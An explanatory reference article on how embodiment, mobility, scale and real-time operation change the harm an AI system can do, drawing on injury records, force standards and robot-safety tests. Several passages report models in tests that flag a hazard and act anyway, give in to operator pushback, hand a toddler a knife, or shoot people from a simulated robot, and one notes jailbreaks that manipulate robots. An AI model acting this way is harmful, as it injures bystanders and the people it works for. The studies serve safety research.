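# How the way an AI system is deployed changes the harm it can do

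## What is harm potential, and what about a deployment changes it?

The harm potential of an AI system is how much harm it could do in a particular deployment, meaning its use in a given place, by given people, with given powers to act. The same model can be deployed in many ways. For example, a language model, which is a program trained on huge amounts of text, can answer questions on a website, or steer a robot if it has a camera feed and a set of motor commands. If the model mistakes one object for another on the website, someone gets a bad answer, but a robot that makes the same mistake while holding a knife could cut someone.

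Safety engineers graded the dangers of machines long before AI, and security groups and governments now grade AI deployments too. Five features of a deployment change how much harm the same model can do. Embodiment means that the system controls a physical machine, and mobility means that the machine can travel. Deployment scale is the number of copies, users or decisions. In real-time operation, the system must respond to events as they happen, often too quickly for a person to check each action. The fifth is how well people can find out afterwards what the system did (traceability) and correct or withdraw it (maintainability).

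### Hazard, harm and exposure

Much of the vocabulary comes from product safety, particularly ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide by two international standards bodies for people who write technical standards. A hazard is a potential source of harm; a kitchen knife is a hazard even in its drawer. Exposure is how often and for how long people or property are within the hazard's reach, and severity is how bad the resulting harm is. Risk combines severity with the probability of harm. According to the guide, that probability depends on exposure, the occurrence of an event that can cause harm, and the possibilities of avoiding or limiting the harm.

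Harm potential is a little narrower than risk. It covers severity, exposure and the chance of stopping a fault in time, but not how often faults occur. In its lexicon of risk terms, OPSS, the British product-safety regulator, similarly bases the level of a hazard on how severe the harm could be and how far it could extend.

The standards bodies define harm as injury or damage to health, property or the environment, which is too narrow for AI. In 2018 journalists found that the Dutch tax authority had used a risk model to wrongly accuse thousands of families of childcare-benefit fraud. Many fell into debt, and the model singled out immigrant families because it treated a second nationality as a warning sign. In *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, Hoffmann and Frase (2023) classify the debt as tangible harm, because an outsider can observe and verify it, and the unequal treatment as intangible harm.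 Their framework, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), requires four elements for an AI harm: an AI system, an affected entity (a person, place or thing), a harm or a reasonable probability of one, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behavior.

Whether a harm counts as an AI harm depends mostly on whether it is directly linked to the AI. The AI need not be the only cause, but the harm must be one that would not have occurred if the AI had not been involved or had behaved differently. Hoffmann and Frase do not count a 2017 accident in Delhi, in which a driverless metro train hit a wall because staff had failed to apply its brakes after a maintenance check. They do count the death of a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, because the AI in a self-driving Uber had difficulty classifying jaywalkers as pedestrians and recognized the victim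 late. The rule is convenient for counting harms but awkward for studying deployments, since the maintenance routine in Delhi was as much a part of that deployment as the software.

Harm potential depends on exposure as well as faults, as another of Hoffmann and Frase's examples shows. A self-driving car fails to see a red light when the sun is at a certain angle. If the car hits a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps clear, it is a near miss, and if the junction is empty, it is only a "harm issue", something that could plausibly do damage later. The fault is the same in all three cases, and the outcome depends on whether someone is in the car's path. The framework does not measure the size of a harm, because Hoffmann and Frase left severity and spread to later versions.

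### A formula for expected harm

Some arithmetic helps to keep these quantities apart. The formula here is this reference's own aid and comes from no standard, though its terms stay close to ISO/IEC's elements of risk:

> expected harm = number of exposures × chance of a fault at each × chance that the fault is not caught in time × loss from an uncaught fault

The terms can be multiplied as long as each is conditional on the ones before it. The third term is the chance of missing a fault given that one has happened, and the fourth is the average loss given that everybody missed it. If exposures differ in kind, an analyst has to multiply the terms separately for each kind and add the results. Harm potential is the same calculation without the chance of a fault.

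| Feature of the deployment | Term it mainly changes | How |
|---|---|---|
| Embodiment | Loss from an uncaught fault | Force, heat and weight can injure people directly |
| Mobility | Number of exposures | The machine keeps meeting new people and things |
| Deployment scale | Number of exposures | More copies and users mean more occasions for harm |
| Real-time operation | Chance that a fault is not caught | Events move on before anyone can check |
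| Traceability and maintainability | Chance of a fault at later exposures | People can find a cause and correct it before it recurs |

That table uses the word "mainly" because some features of a deployment affect both the chance of a fault and the loss it causes. Mobility also raises the chance of a fault, because a machine that moves runs into situations its designers never tested. A quick rollback can reduce the loss from a fault that has already slipped through, if the effects are reversible.

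The result is also an average, so it doesn't show whether faults happen separately or all at once. It is the same whether a thousand copies fail on a thousand different days or all fail on one afternoon after a bad update (a correlated failure). A hospital that could cope with one failure a day might not cope with a thousand in one afternoon.

### One model in three uses

Suppose a company deploys the same language model in a text assistant, an arm bolted to a factory floor, and a robot that walks around a home. The figures below are invented, and the dollar amounts represent injuries as well as financial losses.

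| Use | Exposures a day | Chance of a fault | Chance it goes uncaught | Loss if uncaught | Expected harm a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text assistant (whole service) | 1,000,000 answers | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20 | $200 | $1,000 |
| Factory arm (one machine) | 10 entries into its reach | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | $1,000,000 | $10 |
| Home robot (one machine) | 500 close passes | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2 | $2,000 | $50 |

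The factory arm can kill, but a fence keeps people away from it, and a switch on the gate puts it in a safe state by cutting its power so that it stands still. The home robot has neither safeguard. ISO/IEC note that people can generally control risks more in a workplace than in a home. Most of the robot's uncaught faults lead to bumps or broken plates, and an occasional one leads to a bad fall, so the average loss is modest.

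Which of the three systems is the most dangerous depends on whether we compare them by encounter, by machine or by whole deployment. The arm is the most dangerous per exposure, at $1, compared with $0.10 for the home robot and $0.001 for the text assistant. The order reverses for daily totals, where the assistant ranks first because so many people use it. If the company then sells 10,000 home robots, they rank first, at $500,000 a day.

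The table's least reliable column is the model's chance of a fault, which is the same for all three uses, as though it depended only on the model. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, tested something close to this assumption. They gave seven recent models five unsafe tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner or pouring ammonia and bleach into one cup, and changed only the interface. The models refused 73% of the time when a user asked in text for step-by-step instructions, but only 19% of the time when they saw camera images and commanded the grippers of a simulated two-armed robot. Six of the models then controlled the physical robot in the same way and refused in 18% of 612 trials.

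The transcripts show that the models often failed to recognize the objects. This is only part of the explanation, because the refusal rate was still 18% when the simulated robot's controller was given a list of the objects. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, refused every text request but none of the trials on the real robot.

The study is small. Each task had one wording, and another language model labeled the simulated trials. The robot was a pair of arms working at a table, so the result applies more directly to the factory arm than to walking robots. The study also covers only one kind of fault, obeying a dangerous request. Still, the result is a good reason not to use a figure measured in chat in the robot's row.

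### What incident records show about capability

If deployment matters this much, records of real harm should show it. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, studied the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection of more than 1,200 reported harms and near misses. CSET had already annotated over 200 of the incidents in depth, tracing the chain of events from deployment to harm, and Hoffmann identified six recurring mechanisms in those chains. Those incidents had not been chosen at random, and the database had since grown by more than half, so Hoffmann then sorted a new random sample of 200 to check whether the mechanisms still fit.

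Three of the mechanisms involve intent. In harm by design, the developer builds the system to do damage, as with weapons or apps that make fake nude images of real people. In misuse, a user uses an ordinary system to cause harm, and in an attack, an outsider subverts the system. Most recorded attacks took place in experiments and hurt nobody.

The unintended mechanisms fit the formula better. AI failure, meaning errors, malfunctions and bias, contributed to 89 of the 200 sampled incidents, more than any other mechanism. In Arkansas, an algorithm that set home care hours for disabled people miscalculated them for more than 19% of recipients, and neither the state agency nor the vendor noticed until a lawsuit forced an inspection.

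Failures of human oversight raise the third term, the chance that nobody catches the fault. That chance can be very high even when a deployment formally includes a human check. The testing company ETS ran voice-matching software over recordings of an English test taken by immigrants to Britain, looking for hired stand-ins. Over three years the software flagged 97% of the recordings, which should have been a warning. ETS voided a result only if two employees agreed, yet it still voided more than half of the flagged tests. The British government canceled visas and began deportations based on those results.

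Integration harm, the last of the six, fits the formula worst, because nothing malfunctions. Starbucks's scheduling software matched staff to predicted store traffic, as intended, but it gave employees hours that varied widely and changed at short notice. Chicago's police adopted a gunfire-detection system that led to about 70 dispatches a day, twice the earlier number, and officers then reached emergency callers more slowly. The formula covers such cases only if "fault" includes any action that does harm when nobody steps in, even one the designers wanted.

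None of these systems would count as advanced AI. From cases like them, Hoffmann concludes that the risk of harm so far correlates only weakly with model capabilities, and that the context and governance of design, testing and deployment matter more. This challenges rules that use computing power as a stand-in for danger. But "correlates" is a strong word for the evidence, since Hoffmann argued from examples and computed no correlation. The examples show that a simple system in the wrong place can ruin lives, but not that capability matters little, because nobody knows how many simple and advanced systems were running, or how many decisions each made. There is also a hint in the study that capability does matter, since general-purpose models are more common than specialized ones among the database's misuse cases. Hoffmann's explanation is that they do many things well.

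Incident records generally lack a denominator. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a raw count combines how readily people report incidents, how widely the systems are used, and how often each use does harm, so a rising count could come from any of these. Entries also differ in how much harm they represent, because one entry can cover many cases. The paper's search for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, found two entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The estimated number of harmful conversations behind those entries rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025.

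The records also favor incidents that reporters notice. Hoffmann and Frase found that English-language articles made up more than 99% of the database's reports in March 2023. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, lists unreported incidents and a bias toward large English-speaking companies among its limitations. Slow harms, such as dependence on a chatbot or gradual persuasion, are the most likely to be missed because they rarely produce an event with a date, as *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) observes of incidents involving children. The databases therefore probably undercount the harms most typical of a text assistant.

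Since Hoffmann wrote, capability has become much harder to treat as secondary in at least one field, cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two new OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off, broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never managed it. Outside the laboratory, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. But Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the attackers were using cheap models and ready-made hacking software against weaknesses that defenders already knew about.

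## What does a physical body add to the harm an AI system can do?

A physical body mainly increases the harm from a fault that nobody catches. A chatbot's bad advice causes no physical injury until someone acts on it, and that person may notice the mistake first. A robot can injure someone directly, through the force of its motors or the heat or sharp edge of something it is holding, such as a kettle or drill.

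The damage is also harder to repair. Software can ruin lives, as it did in the Dutch benefits case, but a tax office can at least repay money. Nobody can restore a lost eye. The usual remedy for a fault is to stop the machine. But according to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on AI-controlled robots, a sudden stop can be dangerous when a robot is balancing or holding a load.

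Ordinary instructions can become dangerous depending on the physical situation. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) describes an imagined care home in 2036 where a resident asks a robot for a "nice and toasty" bath. The robot has to turn "toasty" into a temperature. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission warns that water at 140°F (60°C) can cause third-degree burns in six seconds, while at 120°F (49°C) it takes about five minutes. A frail resident may be slow to climb out. A filter for dangerous commands would let "fill the bath" through every time. The survey calls this the action-consequence gap. The same command has different results depending on the state of the world, so nobody can judge its safety from its wording alone.

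A robot also needs cameras and other sensors, which can record people in private places. In 2022 MIT Technology Review reported that test versions of a Roomba vacuum cleaner had photographed a woman on the toilet. Contract workers hired to label such images for AI training had shared them in online groups. The manufacturer replied that its testers had agreed to the recording, but visitors and children in a household rarely sign such agreements.

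A body also limits some kinds of harm. A robot can only be in one place at a time, people nearby can see what it is doing, and each additional robot has to be built. Engineers can cap the force it exerts, regardless of what its software commands.

### Limits on force and pressure

For industrial robots that share a workspace with people, *ISO/TS 15066* (2016), a technical specification from the standards body ISO, sets a maximum force and pressure for each region of the body. The pressure limits come from a German study in which researchers pressed on 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until the pressure began to hurt.

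| Body region | Maximum force (newtons) | Maximum pressure (newtons per cm²) |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 | 110 |
| Skull and forehead | 130 | 130 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 140 |
| Chest (breastbone) | 140 | 120 |
| Back of the hand | 140 | 190–200 |
| Thigh | 220 | 250 |

A force of 65 newtons is roughly the weight of a 6.6 kg (15 lb) object. These force limits apply when the robot traps a body part against something. They double if the person can recoil, except for the face and head. Robots should avoid touching those areas wherever practical.

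To turn a force limit into a speed limit, the specification treats the body part as a spring that absorbs all the energy of the collision:

> maximum speed = maximum force ÷ √(stiffness × effective mass)

The effective mass is the robot's moving mass times the body part's mass, divided by their sum. Suppose the robot's moving mass counts as 10 kg. The specification gives the chest a mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimeter, so the effective mass is 8 kg. With the doubled limit of 280 newtons, the arm may travel at 0.63 meters a second, about half walking pace. If it picks up a 10 kg box, the speed limit falls to 0.48 meters a second. A safe speed therefore depends on what the robot is carrying, and is simple to set on a production line but much harder to set for an AI system that picks up whatever it finds.

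In 2025 ISO moved this material into its main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218. The new edition also replaced the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application", because an arm that is safe holding a foam block can injure someone when it holds a knife. If the tip of a knife touches one square millimeter of skin, a push of only 10 newtons produces a pressure of 1,000 newtons per square centimeter, far above the limit for any part of the body. The limits may be too high for a toddler or a ninety-year-old, because the volunteers were healthy adults.

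### Do the models recognize physical danger?

Limiting a robot's force can't prevent it from running a scalding bath or mixing bleach with ammonia. Avoiding these dangers takes judgment, which Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test in AI models. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) built the second version by using Google's own models to turn American emergency-room records into written scenarios and realistic videos. In one scenario, a three-year-old has a pill in his mouth from his grandmother's pill case. The model under test has to name the most likely injury and its severity, then judge whether a proposed action, such as alerting the grandmother, would reduce the risk. Five people answered the same questions about each case, and the researchers discarded the cases on which the five disagreed.

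On the 319 written scenarios, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 named the right injury 92.3% of the time on average. They were worse at judging actions. The top models scored 74% on whether an action would help and 66% on how bad the injury would then be. On video, accuracy in recognizing risks fell by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and by 40% for GPT-5, but much less for Gemini. Gemini was also the best at identifying the last moment when someone could have prevented the injury, with an average error of 0.75 seconds. A Gemini model wrote the scenarios, which may explain some of Gemini's lead.

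The worst results came from 164 images, each paired with a rule about the robot's own body. For example, a model might be told that it can lift only 10 kg per arm, then asked to point to the objects it may pick up. Models broke the rules in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Better training can probably reduce these violations, since a Gemini robotics model beat all the others after training on only 200 similar examples. But those examples were made the same way as the test, and the models only had to point at objects in a picture, so the improvement may not carry over to a robot lifting real objects.

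Google has since moved closer to real use. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that the company's new model outperforms its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people, and that it halts a humanoid robot when someone comes near. They also announce a benchmark for models that direct a robot's lower-level software. It covers enforcing safety rules, watching the surroundings, judging whether a task is physically feasible and asking a person when an instruction is unclear. However, Google DeepMind warns in *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* that the feature for stopping near people "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system", so a factory could not use it in place of a fence.

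A model can answer questions about a danger correctly and still act dangerously. For that reason, *Look Before You Jump In* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of household hazards, sets two conditions for a proper test. The hazard must be visible in the scene rather than only stated in the instruction, and the model must act.

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six models on eleven laboratory and household tasks that combined harmless-sounding instructions with hazards in the scene. Each model did every task in six settings, from chat questions about an imaginary robot to direct control of a simulated arm. Models took hazardous actions in 14% of chat episodes and 47% of simulator episodes, and one model's rate rose from 2% to 80%. Models whose weights anyone can download accounted for most of the increase. In 73% of the unsafe episodes, the model pointed out the hazard and then acted anyway. Models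 also gave in to a scripted operator's objections about twice as often when controlling a robot as in chat.

These models mentioned the danger and carried on, but others don't notice it. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations. In text the models were nearly always safe, but in control of a simulated robot they often failed to understand their surroundings. Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to expose failures, so 30% is not an estimate of the rate in real homes. The two kinds of failure need different remedies, because better vision would help a robot that doesn't notice the toddler but not one that mentions the hazard and continues.

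Clumsiness currently prevents AI-controlled robots from doing some harm. In a test called RoboHarm, the research group Robocurve gave three models control of real robot arms and repeated five dangerous tasks 20 times with each. Popular AI (2026), in *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison*, reports only 22 safety refusals in 300 trials. Twenty came from Claude Fable 5.1, all in response to an instruction that amounted to stabbing a baby doll. MolmoAct2, which turns images and instructions directly into movements and has no way to refuse in words, completed only six of its 100 trials, largely because it fumbled the rest. This protection is weakening as models improve. *Inspect Robots* (2026), which describes a system for running such tests, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did 33 percentage points better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol on ordinary handling tasks.

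Refusal rates also vary a lot between tests of the same model. Astra completed the doll task in 17 of 20 RoboHarm trials, but in the tests that *Inspect Robots* describes, it refused to mutilate a human-shaped object most of the time. The difference presumably came from the setup, perhaps the prompt or the way the model received its camera images. A refusal rate from one test is therefore weak evidence of how a robot will behave with different software around the model.

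The choice of model can matter a great deal too. In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) had models steer a simulated delivery robot that carried a firearm. GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking a warehouse entrance in 21 of 30 runs, and Gemini 4 Neon shot a man who was beating a worker in 20 of 30. Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Astra 6.2 never shot anyone. Removing the gun would also have prevented the shootings.

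People can also use manipulative instructions to trick robots into dangerous acts. Google DeepMind released a benchmark for resistance to such attacks in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026).

All of this supports the argument in the Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* for protective layers that work even when the AI is wrong, such as zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter. These zones would do little to prevent scalding from a hot bath, but a thermostatic valve would help.

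### Trust in a robot that is present

The people near a robot are often the last check on its mistakes, and its physical body may make them worse at catching those mistakes. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, had a robot guide 26 volunteers, one at a time, to a meeting room. It guided half of them badly. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off an alarm, and the robot pointed away from the door the volunteers had come in through. All 26 followed the robot, including those it had just guided badly.

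The volunteers may have guessed that a university would not put them in real danger, so people might behave differently in a real fire. But *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) reports a similar result without an emergency. A robot in an ordinary house asked people to do odd things, such as pour orange juice on a plant. People who had seen it malfunction rated it as less trustworthy than others did, but were about as willing as others to do what it asked.

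Neither experiment shows that the body was responsible, since people also defer to faulty software on a screen. Bainbridge, Hart and colleagues (2011) tested the effect of physical presence in *The Benefits of Interactions with Physically Present Robots over Video-Displayed Agents*. When a robot asked people to put a stack of books in the trash, they complied more often if it was in the room with them than if they saw it on live video. Li (2015) reviewed 33 experiments in *The Benefit of Being Physically Present* and also found that robots in the room were more persuasive than robots on a screen. People reacted no differently to a real robot shown on a screen than to an animated character, which suggests that sharing the room matters more than having a body.

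These robots followed scripts or commands from hidden operators, and they could not hold a conversation as current models can. Research on newer machines has focused on other questions. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies of humanoid safety and found that most dealt with physical safety, such as avoiding collisions, and fewer with social and ethical matters such as trust.

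### Risks beyond injury, and gaps in the law

In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) list surveillance and misplaced trust among the wider risks in their taxonomy. They also examine American, British and EU law for gaps.

| Kind of risk | Examples | Where the law falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Deliberate harm, accidents | No adequate certification for robots that roam through homes, shops and schools |
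| Informational | Privacy violations, misinformation | Unclear how a passer-by can consent, or who controls the data |
| Economic | Lost jobs, inequality, concentrated power | Few rules of any kind |
| Social | Bias, unclear liability, emotional attachment | Little on attachment, and liability rules written for other machines |

A physical body adds much more to some of these risks than to others. A laundry-folding robot that gives out false information could do little more harm than a smart speaker. A body makes bias more dangerous, because a security robot that wrongly singles someone out could injure that person on the spot. Unlike the other risks, the economic ones arise when robots work well. Perlo and colleagues acknowledge that many of the risks extend those of AI without a body.

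The clearest legal gap concerns general-purpose machines. Regulators can test a car on the roads it will use, but a household robot's uses have no such natural limit. The EU's Machinery Regulation requires machines to stay within a defined task and movement space, which is hard to reconcile with a robot sold on its ability to do almost anything. Perlo and colleagues also point out that few benchmarks exist for such robots and that no law requires their use. More have become available since they wrote, as the tests above show, but nobody has to use them unless a regulator or customer insists.

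Liability is similarly unsettled. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes an authorized company responsible instead of the driver while a car drives itself. A care robot has no driver whose responsibility a company could take over, so an injured resident might have to choose whether to seek compensation from the care home, the manufacturer or the developer of the model. According to the Oxford Martin School article, the product-liability and consumer laws that seem to apply remain untested in such cases.

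### What injury records show

Workplace data on robots are more reassuring than the tests. Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health*, compared American local labor markets that had adopted robots at different rates. An increase of 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers was associated with about 1.2 fewer injuries a year per 100 full-time workers. Injuries probably fell because robots took over heavy and dangerous tasks, and German data in the same study show physically lighter work where robots arrived.

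Some of that gain could come from robots replacing people in the riskiest jobs, which lowers the injury rate even if every other job is as dangerous as before. The displaced workers may also suffer in ways that injury statistics don't include. Gihleb and colleagues found more deaths related to drugs or alcohol and more mental health problems in American areas with more robots.

*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) compared Amazon warehouses with and without robots. Severe injuries were about 40% lower in the warehouses with robots, but minor injuries were 77% higher. Robots that bring shelves to workers spare them long walks and some heavy handling. They also allow a faster pace, and a worker who stands in one place repeating the same reach all day can get hurt. Limits on how hard a robot can press or hit a person don't prevent this kind of injury, because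 the robot never touches the worker.

*Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001-2020* (2026) identifies 1,076 claims, three-quarters of them in manufacturing. In 85% of the claims, the worker needed only medical care or missed no more than a week of work. The other 15% accounted for 91% of the $8.3 million in costs, or about $47,000 per claim, compared with about $800 for each of the less serious claims. Contact with objects and equipment caused 58% of the claims, and overexertion and similar strains another 21%.

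About 76% of the claims involved robotic arms in a workspace shared with people. Workers come near these arms far more often than fenced ones, and the claims, like AI incident records, don't include total exposure, so they don't establish that shared arms are more dangerous.

Most of the machines in these figures did not use AI. Factory arms of the period mostly repeated movements that a technician had programmed, and Amazon's shelf-carrying robots followed routes planned by central software. An arm that repeats one path is easy to fence off, and people working nearby learn where not to stand. A robot that chooses its own movements has neither advantage, and such robots are still too rare to have an injury record. Rachman and colleagues put the number of single-purpose industrial robots in use at around 5 million, compared with a projected 82,000 humanoids shipped in 2026.

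## What changes when the machine can move around?

A machine that moves around transfers energy to whatever it hits, and its surroundings keep changing. A driverless forklift or car may encounter people with no safety training and situations its designers never tested.

### Speed and energy

The energy of a moving object, in joules, depends on its mass in kilograms and its speed in meters per second:

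> kinetic energy = ½ × mass × speed²

Doubling the mass doubles the kinetic energy, but doubling the speed quadruples it. The brakes then have to absorb four times as much energy, so the braking distance quadruples too. The masses and speeds below are round figures for illustration.

| Machine | Mass | Speed | Kinetic energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robot, walking | 68 kg | 1.2 m/s | 49 joules |
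| Sidewalk delivery robot | 40 kg | 1.7 m/s | 58 joules |
| Driverless forklift | 4,000 kg | 1.5 m/s | 4,500 joules |
| Car on a city street | 2,200 kg | 25 mph (11 m/s) | 137,000 joules |
| Car on a freeway | 2,200 kg | 65 mph (29 m/s) | 929,000 joules |

Crashes involving self-driving cars are more often serious when the self-driving car is moving faster. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read companies' crash reports and judged which crashes were serious enough that a reasonable person would have told the police. The share of crashes that met this standard rose from 14% when the self-driving car was standing still to 55% when it was traveling at 45 mph or more.

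Limiting the force of a collision is not enough at these energies. The chest limit in ISO/TS 15066 works out to about 1.6 joules absorbed by the body. That is a threshold for pain rather than injury, and a person absorbs only part of the energy of the machine that hits them, but even the small delivery robot in the table has 58 joules. A mobile machine therefore has to avoid most collisions, so its sensors and software must detect people in time.

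### Bystanders, new conditions and missing fences

The people around a mobile machine change from minute to minute, and most never agreed to the risk, whereas someone who works beside a factory arm has at least taken the job. In 2026, American investigators opened an inquiry after a driverless car from Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, hit a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries.

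A robot that moves around also faces changing conditions. Even in a factory, reflections and dust can disrupt its perception, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). Homes are harder to handle than factories. In Koetsier's *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (2026), Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit warns about children, pets, clutter, shifting light and half-hidden objects. Cass thinks humanoid makers are about a decade behind the driverless-car industry in collecting and learning from failures. iMerit sells data services to AI developers, so it has an interest in that diagnosis, but the difficulties he lists are hard to dispute.

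Fences become impractical too. Until 2026, Digit, a two-legged warehouse robot made by the American company Agility Robotics, had to work behind barriers. An Agility executive says in Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) that a warehouse cannot build plexiglass walls around each of 150 robots. The usual substitute for a fence is to keep robots at a distance from people. Robot carts, for example, monitor the space around them and stop when someone comes too close. Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, pointed out in Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* (2025) that a humanoid's purpose is to touch things, so its designers can't rely on a rule of never touching anything.

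### When stopping is not safe

Cutting the power puts a fixed robot arm in a safe state, but a two-legged robot needs power to stay upright. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that cutting power can cause a fall more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop.

The energy released in a fall is mass × gravity × the height that the center of mass drops. For a 68 kg (150 lb) robot whose center of mass drops 0.8 meters, that is about 530 joules, more than ten times its kinetic energy when walking. This is why a fall can do more harm than a bump, although a person underneath would not absorb all of the energy.

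One way to make a fall less dangerous is for the robot to lower itself first. Agility's newest model, Digit 5, stops or sits when it detects someone nearby. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes it dropping to its knees as a person turns a corner. A kneeling robot has a much shorter distance to fall. But kneeling requires working motors, power and software, so it doesn't help when a motor fails. It may also be a poor option on stairs.

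A stopped machine can be dangerous even if it has no trouble balancing. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, by Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, describes a death at an American water-bottling company in 2015. A driverless forklift had stopped and sounded its alarm because its sensors had detected an obstruction. A worker, probably kneeling under the raised forks and out of the sensor's view, seems to have pulled away a piece of plastic. With the obstruction gone, the forklift started again and the forks came down on him. The manufacturer's instructions called for pressing the emergency stop before clearing an obstruction. The stopped forklift looked safe, but it would stay stopped only until its sensor no longer detected anything.

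A car that stops in traffic can be hit from behind or block an ambulance, and many cars stopping at once can jam a district. Pulling over is often better, but only if the car has correctly detected what is around it. In San Francisco in 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors company. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, as its software was designed to do after some collisions, and dragged her along the road.

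Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often per mile than they rear-ended human drivers, so sudden stops do not seem to have made the cars especially prone to being hit from behind. But the Cruise crash shows that a maneuver meant to reach a safe state can itself cause injury.

### A standard for robots that must balance

*The Future of Humanoid Standards* (Prather, 2025) names falling as the leading safety concern with humanoids, and no existing standard fully covers it. According to BSI, the British standards body, ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of moving around; ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks but excludes machines that must balance; and ISO 13482 covers personal care robots but does not apply in industry.

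A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill this gap. It covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power", whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. By June 2026 ISO had begun consulting its committee on a draft. Novanta, a parts maker in the working group, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline. That would put publication around mid-2028, after a wider round of comments and votes. DIN, the German standards body, lists a planned European version.

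Novanta explains that the group wants to define safe outcomes and let manufacturers decide how to achieve them. This leaves room for new designs but also gives manufacturers a lot of discretion. Employees of two manufacturers, Agility and Boston Dynamics, help lead the American delegation. Their expertise is hard to replace because few other people have operated such machines for long.

Even when it is finished, the standard will apply only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, so it will not cover homes, shops or sidewalks. ISO is also revising ISO 13482, which covers robots in homes, but the policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee argues in IEEE Spectrum's *Home robot safety is all about relationships* (2026) that the revision falls short because it sets no limits and proposes no test methods.

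Companies are moving faster than the standards. Koetsier expected humanoids to leave their safety cages within 18 months of October 2026, or by about April 2028. Xinhua reports that China wants the capacity to deploy humanoids by the ten thousand by the end of 2026, while its draft plan for at least 100 key standards runs to 2028. Agility unveiled Digit 5 nearly two years before ISO 25785-1 is due, so buyers cannot yet check the robot against a finished international standard for balancing robots.

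### Fixed and mobile robots in injury records

*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Sener and Chen, 2024) identifies 77 robot accidents between 2015 and 2022 in the reports that American employers must file after severe injuries, such as amputations.

| | Fixed robots | Mobile robots |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 54 | 23 |
| Injuries | 66 | 27 |
| Typical injuries | Finger amputations, fractures of the head and torso | Fractures of the legs and feet |

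The difference makes sense because fixed robots grip, press and swing at the height of a worker's hands and upper body, while many mobile robots are low carts that run into people's legs. These different injuries require different safeguards. Sanders and colleagues recommend guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect a single hand or foot.

Deaths are even more concentrated among fixed robots. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) identified 41 deaths, of which 34 (83%) involved fixed robots and seven mobile ones. At least 24 people died during maintenance, often while clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. Fences do little to protect workers who have to go inside them. Layne recommends shutting off the power completely and locking it off before anyone enters.

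Neither study includes a count of the robots in use, so neither shows that fixed robots are more dangerous than mobile ones. Mobile robots caused 30% of the severe accidents that Sanders and colleagues found, so they caused more severe accidents per machine than fixed robots only if they made up less than 30% of the robots in those workplaces. They caused 17% of the deaths that Layne found, and may well have made up less than 17% of robots for most of the period Layne studied. That would make them deadlier per machine than fixed robots, but this is a guess.

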